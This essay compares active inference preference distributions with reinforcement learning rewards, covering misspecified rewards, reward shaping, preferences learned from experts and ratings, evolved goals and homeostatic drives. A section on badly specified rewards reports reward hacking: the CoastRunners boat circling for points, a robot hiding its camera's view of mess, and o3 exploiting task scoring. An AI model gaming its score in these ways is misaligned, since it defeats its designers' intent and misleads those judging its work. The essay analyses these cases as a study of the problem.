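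The boundary between agent and environment is partly conventional. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard introductory textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. They therefore place the reward outside the agent, even when machinery inside the same robot computes it. By their rule, a fixed preference vector also belongs to the environment, because the agent can't change it.

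The shortcut also adds another designer, since someone decided that catching a fruit is worth a point and someone else decided that AXIOM should prefer points. The researchers generated the games with the help of a large language model, so no person may have individually chosen some of the events that AXIOM pursues. A point in Fruits matters indirectly, through a scoring rule that AXIOM's designers adopted as their measure of success.

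### Whether preferences avoid badly specified rewards

A reward is badly specified when an agent can collect it without doing what its designer wanted. Sajid and colleagues claim that active inference "bypasses this problem" by replacing the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. They illustrate the problem with a thermostat, asking whether an agent rewarded for turning on the heating should get that reward only in winter.

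A preference for a room at 20 °C avoids this question because it describes the result and leaves the agent to work out when heating is needed. A reward can describe the same result if the designer gives it for every minute the room is at 20 °C, in any season. The benefit comes from specifying an outcome instead of an action, which both frameworks allow.

When designers reward the wrong outcome, a reinforcement learning agent can score well without doing what they intended. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known example, an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent was rewarded for points. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and went round in circles hitting them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and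 never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

An active inference agent that preferred a high score would have the same reason to stay in the lagoon. The Boltzmann formula turns a bad reward function into an equally bad preference distribution, in which each extra point the boat earns by circling makes the outcome e<sup>β</sup> times as probable. Either a preference or a reward for crossing the finish line would have prevented this.

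Far more capable systems have since shown the same problem. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the way some of its tasks were scored. Although o3 is a language model and not an active inference agent, its behaviour gives some idea of what to expect when a capable system works towards a score that only approximates what people want. Expected free energy contains no term for the difference between such a score and what people want.

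Sajid and colleagues have a better case when the agent learns its preferences, because the designer can't then specify them badly. But a designer who wanted the Frisbee would get the hole-seeking agent, with no error in the preference vector to correct. Learned preferences don't solve the problem of telling the agent what to do, because the designer no longer tries to tell it. Agents that infer a reward from people's behaviour still aim to do what someone wants, but they have their own difficulties.

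### Helpful hints that mislead

Designers can also introduce errors when they try to make a good reward easier to learn from. A reward for finishing a race gives an untrained agent almost no feedback, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm did this for an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

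Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe way to add such hints in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a "potential" Φ(s), for instance one that rises closer to the goal, and pays the agent the change in potential at each move:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting (γ = 1), a step that raises the potential by 1 earns 1 point, and a step back loses that point. Any path that returns to its starting point therefore earns a total of zero from these hints, however long it is. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that hints of this form never change which policies are best, and that no other form can guarantee this without further knowledge of the environment.

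The hints in a hand-written C usually come without that guarantee. The grid-world agent's soft goals reward it for being near tile 9, whereas a potential would reward it for getting nearer. Suppose there is a wall between tiles 6 and 9, and the agent is on tile 6, one move from the goal by the designer's count, which ignores the wall. At a temperature of 1, the log preference for a tile falls by 1 nat for each move between it and the goal. The agent loses 2 nats by staying put for two steps, and 3 nats over the first two steps of the way round, through tiles 5 and 8. An agent that looked only two moves ahead and chose only by its log preferences would never leave tile 6. The goal shaping on that grid did worse by this measure, since it gave some equally short routes bad scores.

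A designer could build Ng's hints into a preference distribution. Each hint depends on two successive states, and *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* handles such rewards by redefining each state to include the previous one. The added log preferences then cancel out over a plan as added rewards do, provided that every place where the plan could end has the same potential. The designer has to choose to set up the preference distribution this way, because active inference doesn't require it.

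### Satisfying the camera instead of the room

Another weakness of a preference over observations is that the agent can satisfy it by changing what it sees without changing the world. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and others imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore disables its own vision.

Suppose an active inference version of this robot can try to clean the room, or can hang a picture of a tidy room in front of its camera. It knows what both actions do. Every state produces a clear image, so its expected free energy is just the risk, in nats:

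| Preference for a tidy image | Cleaning that works 90% of the time | Cleaning that works 95% of the time | Hanging the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.084 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.367 | 0.148 | 0.001 |

The robot hangs the picture in three of the four cases, the exception being the one with the milder preference and the more reliable cleaning. In that case, seeing the actual room would give the robot about 0.20 nats of information about whether the cleaning had worked, while seeing the picture would give it none. A robot that only maximised its expected log preference would hang the picture in all four cases.

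The value of information gives some protection, which a plain reward for tidy images lacks, but this protection weakens as the designer makes the preference stronger. Raising the preference for a tidy image from 0.98 to 0.999 makes the penalty for seeing mess so large that the robot avoids looking.

The more reliable remedy is to write the preference over hidden states. If C assigns a probability of 0.98 to a tidy room, using the picture has a risk of 3.91 nats, because the robot knows that the room behind it is still a mess. Cleaning that works 90% of the time has a risk of 0.084 nats, as before. This approach requires more of the generative model, which must now include a state for a tidy room and accurately represent how pictures and cameras affect what the robot sees.

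An agent that treats reward as its preferred observation can't use this remedy without giving up the shortcut. AXIOM's model contains balls, paddles and positions, but AXIOM has no preferences about them. If it found a bug in one of the games that gave points for pressing a button in an empty corner, none of its preferences would discourage it from staying there and pressing the button.

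## Agents that take their preferences from human demonstrations and ratings

Some goals are hard to write down but easy to recognise. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* sketches a soft companion robot that looks after its owner's well-being, a job with no goal tile, set-point or score, and notes that what such an agent should prefer is "often far from trivial". The designer can let other people supply the preferences by showing the agent what to do or rating how well it does.

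### Copying an expert

A demonstration can help even when the goal is obvious. In the hill-climbing task Mountain Car, a designer would normally write the preference as a bell curve centred on the hilltop. But the car has to back away from the hilltop to build up speed, which lowers its log preference. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) call the bell curve a global preference and replace it with a local one, which specifies what the agent should observe next given what it observes now.

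A neural network estimates the local preference from recordings of experts. Each recording is cut into pairs of consecutive observations, and the network is trained on 5,000 pairs to predict the second observation from the first. Its prediction serves as the preference distribution. For example, if the experts rolled backwards from the valley floor, an agent there prefers to see itself slightly further back. The experts were pre-trained reinforcement learning agents from a public collection rather than people.

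The grid-world agents scored every possible policy, which is hopeless over hundreds of moves. Shin and colleagues instead score one step at a time:

$$R_t = \underbrace{\log \tilde p(o_{t+1}|o_t)}_{\text{log preference}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{q(s_{t+1}|o_{t+1})}{p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Here p is the agent's prediction of the next hidden state, and q is its belief once it has the new observation. The expected free energy of an action a, for an agent that acts as well as it can afterwards, is

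$$G(s_t,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[-R_t + \min_{a'} G(s_{t+1},a')\big]$$

An action's expected free energy (G) is the G of the best action in the next state minus R, so a step with an R of −1 into a state whose best action has a G of 4 has a G of 5. With the signs reversed, this is the Bellman equation, which in reinforcement learning defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. Expected free energy is therefore a negative value function, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can estimate it.

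The agent usually takes the action with the lowest estimated G and sometimes a random one. After each step, it adjusts its model of the world to better fit what it observed, and moves its estimate of G towards the right-hand side of the equation. In the main version, it also trains at this stage on the experts' recordings, which cover parts of the hill it can't yet reach.

Shin and colleagues compared this agent with one that had a hand-written global preference, and with two standard ways of learning from an expert. Behavioural cloning learns which action the expert took in each situation and takes the same one. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour probable. The results are learning curves averaged over 50 runs:

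| Task | Against a hand-written preference | Against behavioural cloning | Against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Far better; the hand-written version learned little | About equal | Better, in far fewer episodes |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | Learned faster | Worse | Better |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | Not run; no clear goal to write | About equal | Maximum entropy failed to learn |

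The Mountain Car result makes a good case against a single bell curve. The other results are less impressive. The maximum entropy method was at a disadvantage because it needed the continuous states divided into cells, and behavioural cloning matched or beat the new method on every task without using preferences. One possible advantage of the preference network is that it needs only the expert's observations, whereas cloning also needs the actions. A version that didn't reuse the recordings in the second stage did slightly better on CartPole but worse on the other two tasks. Epistemic value made no significant difference, though it slowed early learning on CartPole. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the untrained model's unreliable estimates.

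In *World model learning from demonstrations with active inference*, Wei, Garcia and colleagues set out to learn drivers' model of the world, which most researchers write in advance. They fitted active inference agents to recordings of people driving, and the resulting models drove in a human-like way.

### A hearing aid that asks for approval

People who can't demonstrate what they want may still recognize it when they get it. Bert de Vries's group in Eindhoven has worked for years on hearing aids. Wearers can tell that a restaurant is too noisy, but not which of the device's parameters to change. A device with ten parameters and five values for each has nearly ten million possible settings.

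*AIDA* (Podusenko, van Erp and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that searches for hearing aid settings on the wearer's behalf. When she can't follow a conversation, she taps her watch and the agent immediately tries another setting. She can also signal approval but doesn't have to, so the agent records silence as missing data. From her yes-or-no answers, it estimates how likely she is to approve of each setting in each kind of acoustic surroundings. It picks the next setting by expected free energy, which weighs the chance of approval against how much the agent would learn from her answer.

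The engineers chose everything else. They gave the agent two controls, one for the loudness of speech and one for background noise, and a grid of candidate values. They assumed that similar settings get similar answers, and they chose the form of the function that measures similarity. Most importantly, they wrote the preference distribution, which covers the wearer's answers and gives yes a higher probability. This preference never changes as the agent learns which settings will get a yes, much as AXIOM learns which events earn points.

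That fixed preference also limits how much the agent explores. If the preference for a yes were 0.99, for example, a setting with a 60% chance of approval would score about 1.4 nats higher than one with a 30% chance. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most 0.69 nats of information, so the agent would never try the less promising setting just to learn from it.

Podusenko and colleagues tested 80 copies of the agent on a simulated wearer, with 80 tries each. Sixty-six got at least one yes. Those copies needed a mean of 37.8 tries (median 29.5) to get their first, too many to help a real wearer during a restaurant visit. The program was too slow for a trial with actual wearers, and work on its successor, AIDA-2, has not yet established whether the approach is practical for them. In *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement*, Hidalgo-Araya, Trésor and colleagues (2026)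 built and tested the new sound processing but left the part that learns from wearers to a companion paper.

In *Learning Where to Park*, Ergul, van de Laar and colleagues from the same group built a wheeled robot that learned its parking position from an observer's ratings and then steered there. The observer supplied the set-point that an engineer would have typed into a robot arm.

### Inferring a reward, or training one on ratings

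Both approaches resemble older and much more widely used methods in reinforcement learning. The counterpart of learning from an expert is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. The hearing aid has a direct counterpart in *Personalization of Hearing Aid Compression by Human-In-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which replaces the usual predefined reward with one modelled on the wearer's preferences.

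Ratings matter most today in training language models. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which is usually itself a fine-tuned language model, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains, and which gives any response a single number. In the common formula, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

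$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 2 points higher than response B, there is an 88% chance that a person prefers A. As with the preference vector, only the differences between scores matter. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

The reward model is used in place of the raters, but it does not always match their preferences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that similarly trained reward models differed from one another and gave a biased picture of human preferences. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on six kinds of preference and found that they often did poorly at capturing several at once. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how developers have replaced some human ratings with those of an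 AI system that follows written principles. It also describes newer methods, such as DPO, that train the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) applies active inference to conversations with a language model. It scores the model's possible next moves by expected free energy, so that the system learns about the user while steering towards responses it prefers. As with the hearing aid, the system learns from the user's reactions, but someone still has to specify which reactions are good.

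### Two couriers who ride the same way

All these methods have difficulty identifying preferences because different preferences can produce the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward function giving every action the same reward is consistent with anything an agent does. Even if such trivial reward functions are ruled out, the demonstrations may not include the choice that would distinguish between two sensible explanations.

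Suppose a delivery robot watches a courier who can take a park path, which is short and quiet, or a ring road, which is long and loud. She takes the park path on 90% of her trips. Here are two preference distributions she might have:

| Kind of trip | Courier who cares about time | Courier who cares about noise |
|---|---|---|
| Short and quiet | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Short and loud | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Long and quiet | 0.05 | 0.45 |
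| Long and loud | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each distribution makes the park path nine times as probable as the ring road, so an agent that chooses by the softmax of −G takes the park path 90% of the time under either one. The robot then moves to another town, where it can go past a building site (short and loud) or along a canal (long and quiet). It goes past the building site nine times out of ten with the first distribution, and takes the canal equally often with the second. A thousand more trips in the first town wouldn't help distinguish the two distributions, because those trips depend only on the ratio between the top and bottom rows.

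Shin and colleagues claim that their method frees inverse reinforcement learning from this problem. It does give a definite answer for the situations in the recordings, but only by assuming that the expert wanted to observe whatever they observed next. Applied to the courier, the method would put 90% on short, quiet trips, 10% on long, loud ones and nothing on the other two. In the second town, neither option would have appeared in the recordings, so the choice would depend on how the network happened to extrapolate. The method also treats means as ends, as goal shaping did on the nine-tile grid. The car learns to prefer rolling backwards, with no record that the expert did so only to get up the hill.

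A better way to identify the reward is to observe the demonstrator in more than one environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the demonstrator chooses with a particular kind of randomness.

People may not choose in the way that standard models assume. Their behaviour depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. A courier who rides past a noisy building site might be in a hurry, or might not know about the quieter route along the canal. If she doesn't know about it, a robot that assumes she has a perfect map will wrongly infer that she likes noise. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from the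 standard assumptions before the inferred reward goes wrong.

Ratings are ambiguous in the same way. If the more accurate of two answers is usually also the longer one, a reward model that scores answers by length will fit the raters' choices about as well as one that scores them by accuracy. The hearing-aid wearer's tap on her watch could likewise mean that the background is too loud, the speech is distorted, or her friend is mumbling.

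### Whose preference is it now?

Training set the numbers in the preference network of Shin's agent, and a person could not easily read them off it. The designer of Heins's gambler, by contrast, could point to the −4. But the preferences of Shin's agent still came from a designer's goal, through two rounds of training. People wrote a reward for reaching the hilltop, the experts learned from that reward to roll backwards, and the agent learned from the experts to prefer rolling backwards.

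The hearing aid is a clearer case of derived significance. Following a conversation matters to the wearer, whatever the engineers think, and turning down the background noise matters because it helps her. The agent is useful because it has no preference about noise independent of hers. If she started to enjoy the bustle of the restaurant, a good agent would turn the noise back up.

One reply is that people also get many of their values by copying. A boy takes up fishing because his father fishes, and twenty years later nobody would say that he only has his father's preference on loan. If copying doesn't make his love of fishing any less his, it is unclear why it should disqualify an agent. (Whether a value that someone deliberately implants can be one's own is a wider dispute, which a later section takes up.)

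The reply is right that copying alone settles nothing. But the boy also got cold, got bored and felt proud of his first trout. Although fishing was his father's idea, these reactions were his own and could have made him give it up. For the comparison to hold, something would have to go well or badly for the agent apart from the preference it copied, and that would have to affect whether it kept the preference. Experience alone isn't enough, since the FrozenLake agent formed its preferences by counting whatever happened to it. The hearing-aid agent changes course when things go badly for the wearer, rather than for the agent itself.

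Requiring every copied value to pass such a test would be too strict. Most people never question how they learned to hold a fork, and the habit is still theirs. But a person with a sore wrist would soon hold it differently, and Shin's agent has nothing like that soreness to make it change what it copied. If the experts had parked at the bottom of the valley, the agent would have learned to park there too, and it would have scored well on the only measure it has.

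## Simulated creatures with evolved or bodily preferences

A person will change a copied habit if it makes their wrist sore, because their body can be harmed. Researchers have tried to give simulated creatures something comparable in two ways. Some select the goals a creature starts life with through survival, and others give it bodily needs and make it prefer to keep them satisfied.

### Creatures that inherit their goals

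David Ackley and Michael Littman ran the classic experiment on inherited goals, described in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). They asked whether simulated creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. The creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls they can bump into. A creature dies if it runs out of energy or a carnivore kills it. If it stores enough energy, it reproduces, either by copying its genes with some mutations or by mixing them with a neighbour's.

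Each creature has two small neural networks. The action network takes in what the creature senses and chooses one of four directions. The evaluation network uses the same information to produce a single number for how good the situation is. The genes fix the evaluation network for life, and *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes it as holding "innate goals and desires". The genes also give the action network its starting settings, but the creature changes these as it learns.

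To learn, the creature compares its present evaluation with the previous one. If a step towards a plant raises the number from 0.4 to 0.6, the creature becomes more likely to make that move in similar circumstances, and a fall makes the move less likely. The evaluation network serves much the same purpose as a fixed preference vector. But Ackley and Littman didn't choose its settings, and a creature may well be born with a network that rates being near walls highly. It will then learn to walk into them, and will probably die before reproducing.

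Mitchell and Forrest point out that the program contains no formula for scoring creatures. In most engineering uses of simulated evolution, a programmer writes a fitness function that determines which individuals reproduce. In this program, a creature's number of offspring depends only on what happens to it during its life.

### How long the populations lasted

Ackley and Littman compared populations by how long they took to die out. Mitchell and Forrest report that populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The original paper reported few of its settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world and ran it again in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

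Their grid measures 100 by 100 tiles. A creature can store 100 units of energy and spends 0.3 on each move, so it can make about 333 moves on a full store. Each carnivore attack or collision with a wall costs a tenth of full health. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each kind of population and stopped every trial at 2,000 steps:

| Population | Mean survival in steps | Trials still going at step 2,000 |
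|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The three original conditions ranked in the same order as before, but evolution contributed little. Adding evolution to learning gained about 61 steps, and some of that gain may come from inherited behaviour instead of inherited goals, since the genes carry both. Without learning, evolving populations died out sooner than creatures that wandered at random.

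Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also built creatures that used two soft if–then rules in place of each network. These populations lasted 1,277 steps on average with learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning alone. Even with learning alone, they lasted longer than the neural creatures did with both. In these trials, a better way of representing behaviour helped more than evolved goals did. However, 2,000 steps give selection little time to work, whereas Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for more than three million.

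### Goals that stop mattering

Over these longer periods, the inherited goals changed in a way that complicates the link between evolution and survival. In early generations, the genes that made creatures rate being near food as good varied little across the population, while the genes for starting behaviour varied a lot. Creatures had to learn to approach food, and could do so only if they rated it highly. In later generations the pattern reversed. Creatures started life approaching food, so rating it highly mattered less.

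Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals first had to learn gradually becomes innate. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined its strength. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), Batali and Grundy argued more generally that an animal's way of evaluating its actions has to evolve along with the actions themselves. They gave the example of pain, which animals feel from many of the things that damage them.

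Ackley and Littman also reported an effect they called shielding, in which good enough inborn behaviour lets a creature survive with an evaluation network that would teach it the wrong things, so selection stops removing bad goals. For example, a creature might run from carnivores by instinct even though its evaluation network assigns them a high value. Its ancestors' survival would explain the instinct but not the high value. An evolved goal therefore doesn't always serve survival, even in a thriving population.

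People can misjudge what helps a population too. Kevin Kelly recounts in *Out of Control* that Ackley noticed his best-adapted creatures weren't using some resources, and edited their genes so that they would. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations stayed smaller, and Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations. Kelly takes this as proof that what is best for an individual may not be best for its species. One informal experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it suggests that the person who wrote the rules of this world could not easily tell which genes would do well in it.

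### A reward for water that nobody wrote

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treat inherited goals as a search problem. They distinguish between the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, which measures how well its life went. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness across a range of environments, and it need not reward fitness itself.

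In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and their locations vary between environments. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 per step, or after ten steps on average. A thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness increases by one for each step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking doesn't directly increase it.

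The agent is a Q-learner, like some of those on the frozen lake. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving one value to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent receives 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but they made water so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

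The penalty helps because it gives the agent feedback as soon as it drinks. If only eating were rewarded, the agent would have to walk from the water to the food and eat before any reward could be credited to drinking. An agent that already knew the rules and could plan far enough ahead wouldn't need the penalty. The best reward function therefore depends on the learner's limitations as well as its environment.

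In the table, not being hungry is worth twice as much to a thirsty agent as to one that isn't thirsty, which would surprise most designers. The difference probably has no deeper meaning. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it gets the 1.0 only if thirst returns just after a meal, which happens about one time in ten. Selection can produce values that nobody expected because those values hardly affect the result.

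The second experiment replaced food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent opens the box and eats on the next step. In one condition, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The search found a reward function, among 54,000 candidates, that penalizes a hungry agent less when a box is half-open (−0.01) than in other situations (−0.05). An agent with this reward learns to open boxes while they are still empty, so it can eat as soon as food appears. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still has to learn this skill after step 10,000.

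Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity in animals. The agent opens empty boxes for the reward, although the search selected that reward only because it led to more food later. The agent would have the same reward for opening them even if the food never came.

### Could a preference distribution evolve?

Active inference researchers often describe an animal's preferences as a product of evolution. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, write that organisms act to fulfil prior expectations that encode the evolutionary value of their states. A person supplied those expectations for Heins's gambler and Pezzato's robot arm. The creatures that Ackley, Littman, Singh and others studied got their goals through selection, but they are reinforcement learners without a preference distribution.

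It would be simple to let an active inference agent's preferences evolve. The entries of C could be the genes, changing slightly at random in each generation, and agents that survived longer would leave more copies. But the results might differ from those for a reinforcement learner. If the four rewards in the table became entries of C, at one nat per point, the preference distribution would be about 15%, 16%, 43% and 26%. The crucial difference of 0.04 would make being hungry without thirst only 4% more probable than being hungry and thirsty. Over a single step, an information gain of more than 0.04 nats would outweigh it. Selection would have to find the right scale for the preferences as well as the right order, or the agent might explore when it needed to drink.

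Adding the same amount to every reward leaves an active inference agent's preference distribution unchanged, but it can change how a Q-learner explores. Singh's agents start out expecting almost no reward from any action, so a negative reward for a familiar action makes untried actions look better. The researchers suggest that this is why reward functions without negative values did so poorly in the first experiment.

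### Reward as relief from a need

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin used it to explain where rewards come from. Their agent has an internal state h and a set point h*, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings h closer to h*. With squared distance, the drive D and the reward r are

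$$D(h) = (h^* - h)^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

With a set point of 100, the value of 10 units of food depends on how hungry the agent is:

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 70 | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same food is worth five times as much at level 70 as at level 90, and it is harmful to an agent that is already full. A reward function that gives a fixed number of points per meal does not capture these differences. The fivefold difference comes from squaring the distance. With plain distance, the food would be worth 10 at either level. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula covers several needs at once and has adjustable exponents, so a modeller still decides how steeply value rises with need.

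They also showed that an agent that maximises these rewards keeps its body close to the set point. With a discount of γ, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D(h_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(h_t)$$

The agent can't change its starting drive, D(h<sub>0</sub>), so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives small. This holds only if the discount factor γ is below 1. Without discounting, the rewards over a finite life add up to the starting drive minus the final one, so an agent that starved until the end and then ate would score as well as one that ate every day.

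The model accounts for some behaviour that seems wasteful. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and rats that have learned to expect it warm up beforehand. This temporarily raises their temperature above its set point but reduces the drop that follows.

In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield ask who designs the reward function for an animal that has no programmer. They draw on theories like this one, in which animals track their current and desired internal states and try to reduce the distance between them. This explains well why an animal values food differently over the course of a day, but not where the desired state comes from. If a programmer changed the set point from 100 to 5, the formula would reward an agent for starving. An agent at level 20 would lose 400 points by eating 10 units of food and gain 200 by letting its level fall to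 10.

### The body as a set of precise preferences

Active inference describes bodily needs in almost the same way. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called the quantities an organism must keep within bounds to stay alive "essential variables". Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, treats them as high-precision prior preferences, such as a preference for a body temperature of 37 °C.

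The two approaches use closely related mathematics. With a bell-curve preference, the log preference also falls with the squared distance from the preferred level, and the precision sets how fast. If the preferred food level is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the meal at level 70 raises the log preference by 2.5 nats and the meal at level 90 raises it by 0.5 nats, which is still a ratio of five to one.

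Precision also lets the agent rank its needs. Suppose an animal's preferences have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C for body temperature and 20 beats per minute for heart rate. Being 2 °C too hot carries a penalty of 8 nats, while a heart rate 60 beats per minute above the preferred value carries one of 4.5, so the animal would accept the fast heartbeat to avoid overheating. According to Deane, the organism can also adjust these precisions to the situation. An animal fleeing from a predator can tolerate a racing heart for a while, but it can tolerate much less change in core temperature or blood acidity.

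Planning matters because the body responds slowly. Pezzulo and colleagues note that blood sugar may not change until minutes or hours after a meal, and that no muscle can raise it directly. They propose that the brain learns a model linking actions and sensations to later bodily changes, such as the taste of a burger to a later rise in blood sugar. The animal can then eat before its blood sugar becomes dangerously low. Predictable sensations such as taste and a full stomach stand in for blood sugar, the variable that has to stay within bounds. These sensations can mislead, as when an artificial sweetener tastes of sugar but provides almost none.

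Alexander Tschantz, Laura Barca and others simulated several forms of interoceptive control in *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using active inference* (2022). Interoception is sensing the body's internal state. A homeostatic agent corrects a deviation after it occurs, an allostatic agent anticipates it, and a goal-directed agent plans actions in the outside world to deal with it. All of them try to reduce the difference between expected and actual bodily sensations. In the simulations, the forms of control corresponded to different generative models, so an agent can become much better at looking after its body without changing what it prefers.

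That result is useful for modelling animals, but it is also a reason for caution about the artificial agents. The skill comes from the model of the body, while the modeller supplies the preferred bodily state. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* likewise used a prewritten rule to weight its agent's hunger and thirst. A preferred blood-sugar level of 100 enters the formula in the same way as a preferred joint angle of 1 radian, although words like "hunger" and "thirst" make bodily preferences sound more personal.

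### When death is a line of code

A defender of simulated bodies can reply that their variables have consequences. A creature in the rebuilt world dies if its energy reaches zero, whereas a robot arm that misses its target tries again. The creature's preference for food therefore serves a purpose regardless of anyone's opinion of food.

But the energy in that world doesn't power anything. The computer's electricity runs the creature's networks, so the creature moves just as well with an energy of 1 as with 90. It dies because the program checks its energy and removes it at zero. If a programmer deleted that check, a creature with an energy of −40 would keep walking. An animal needs no such check, because its muscles and brain run on energy from food.

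The program's rules are as fixed for the simulated creature as physical laws are for animals, and nothing inside the grid could escape the check on energy. Simulated death therefore can't be dismissed just because someone programmed it. But it comes about differently from an animal's death, because an animal's body falls apart when its processes stop maintaining it, while the simulated creature was never maintaining itself.

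A simulated creature's death is also reversible, because a researcher who has saved the random seed can rerun the creature's life exactly. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo reused the same seeds to give different populations identical starting conditions. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) notes that humans and animals, by contrast, have to learn without being able to replay their past choices.

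Singh's agents can't die even in this limited sense, since they run for the full 75,000 steps however hungry they are. Their rewards are selected by a fitness count that the researchers chose, and the search found the thirst penalty because it raised that count. If the researchers had instead counted steps spent in the north-west room, the search would have found rewards that kept the agent there.

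Ackley and Littman's creatures have a stronger claim to goals of their own. No one scored them or decided that they should rate food highly. Later creatures have those ratings because earlier creatures that had them left more descendants. People's basic purposes also have a history in natural selection, but that comparison needs its own argument. The programmers may be surprised by what their creatures come to like, as Ackley was by how badly his improved genes served the population.

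As with the FrozenLake agent's preference for holes, this surprise doesn't show that the outcome matters to the creature. The creature's selection history does connect its preference to continued existence, a connection the FrozenLake agent lacked. But the connection is to the survival of a lineage, and an individual creature with shielded bad goals still belongs to a surviving lineage.

### Machines that can be damaged

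Simulated bodies may have nothing real to lose, so Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building machines that do in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They observe that AI researchers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. Man and Damasio want machines that regulate their own condition, as living bodies do, and so have a reason to care about their actions.

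Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials that can tear or wear out, with sensors throughout to detect damage and strain. Engineers usually make robots tough, so that the controller can ignore most of what happens to the body. Man and Damasio's machine would learn how events around it relate to the state of its own body, and use this to evaluate its actions. They suggest that such machines could develop equivalents of feelings.

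Using a physical robot answers part of the objection about deleted records. A torn gripper holds things badly whether or not a program checks for the tear, and restarting the software won't repair it. The robot would also have a single history that nobody could replay from a saved seed.

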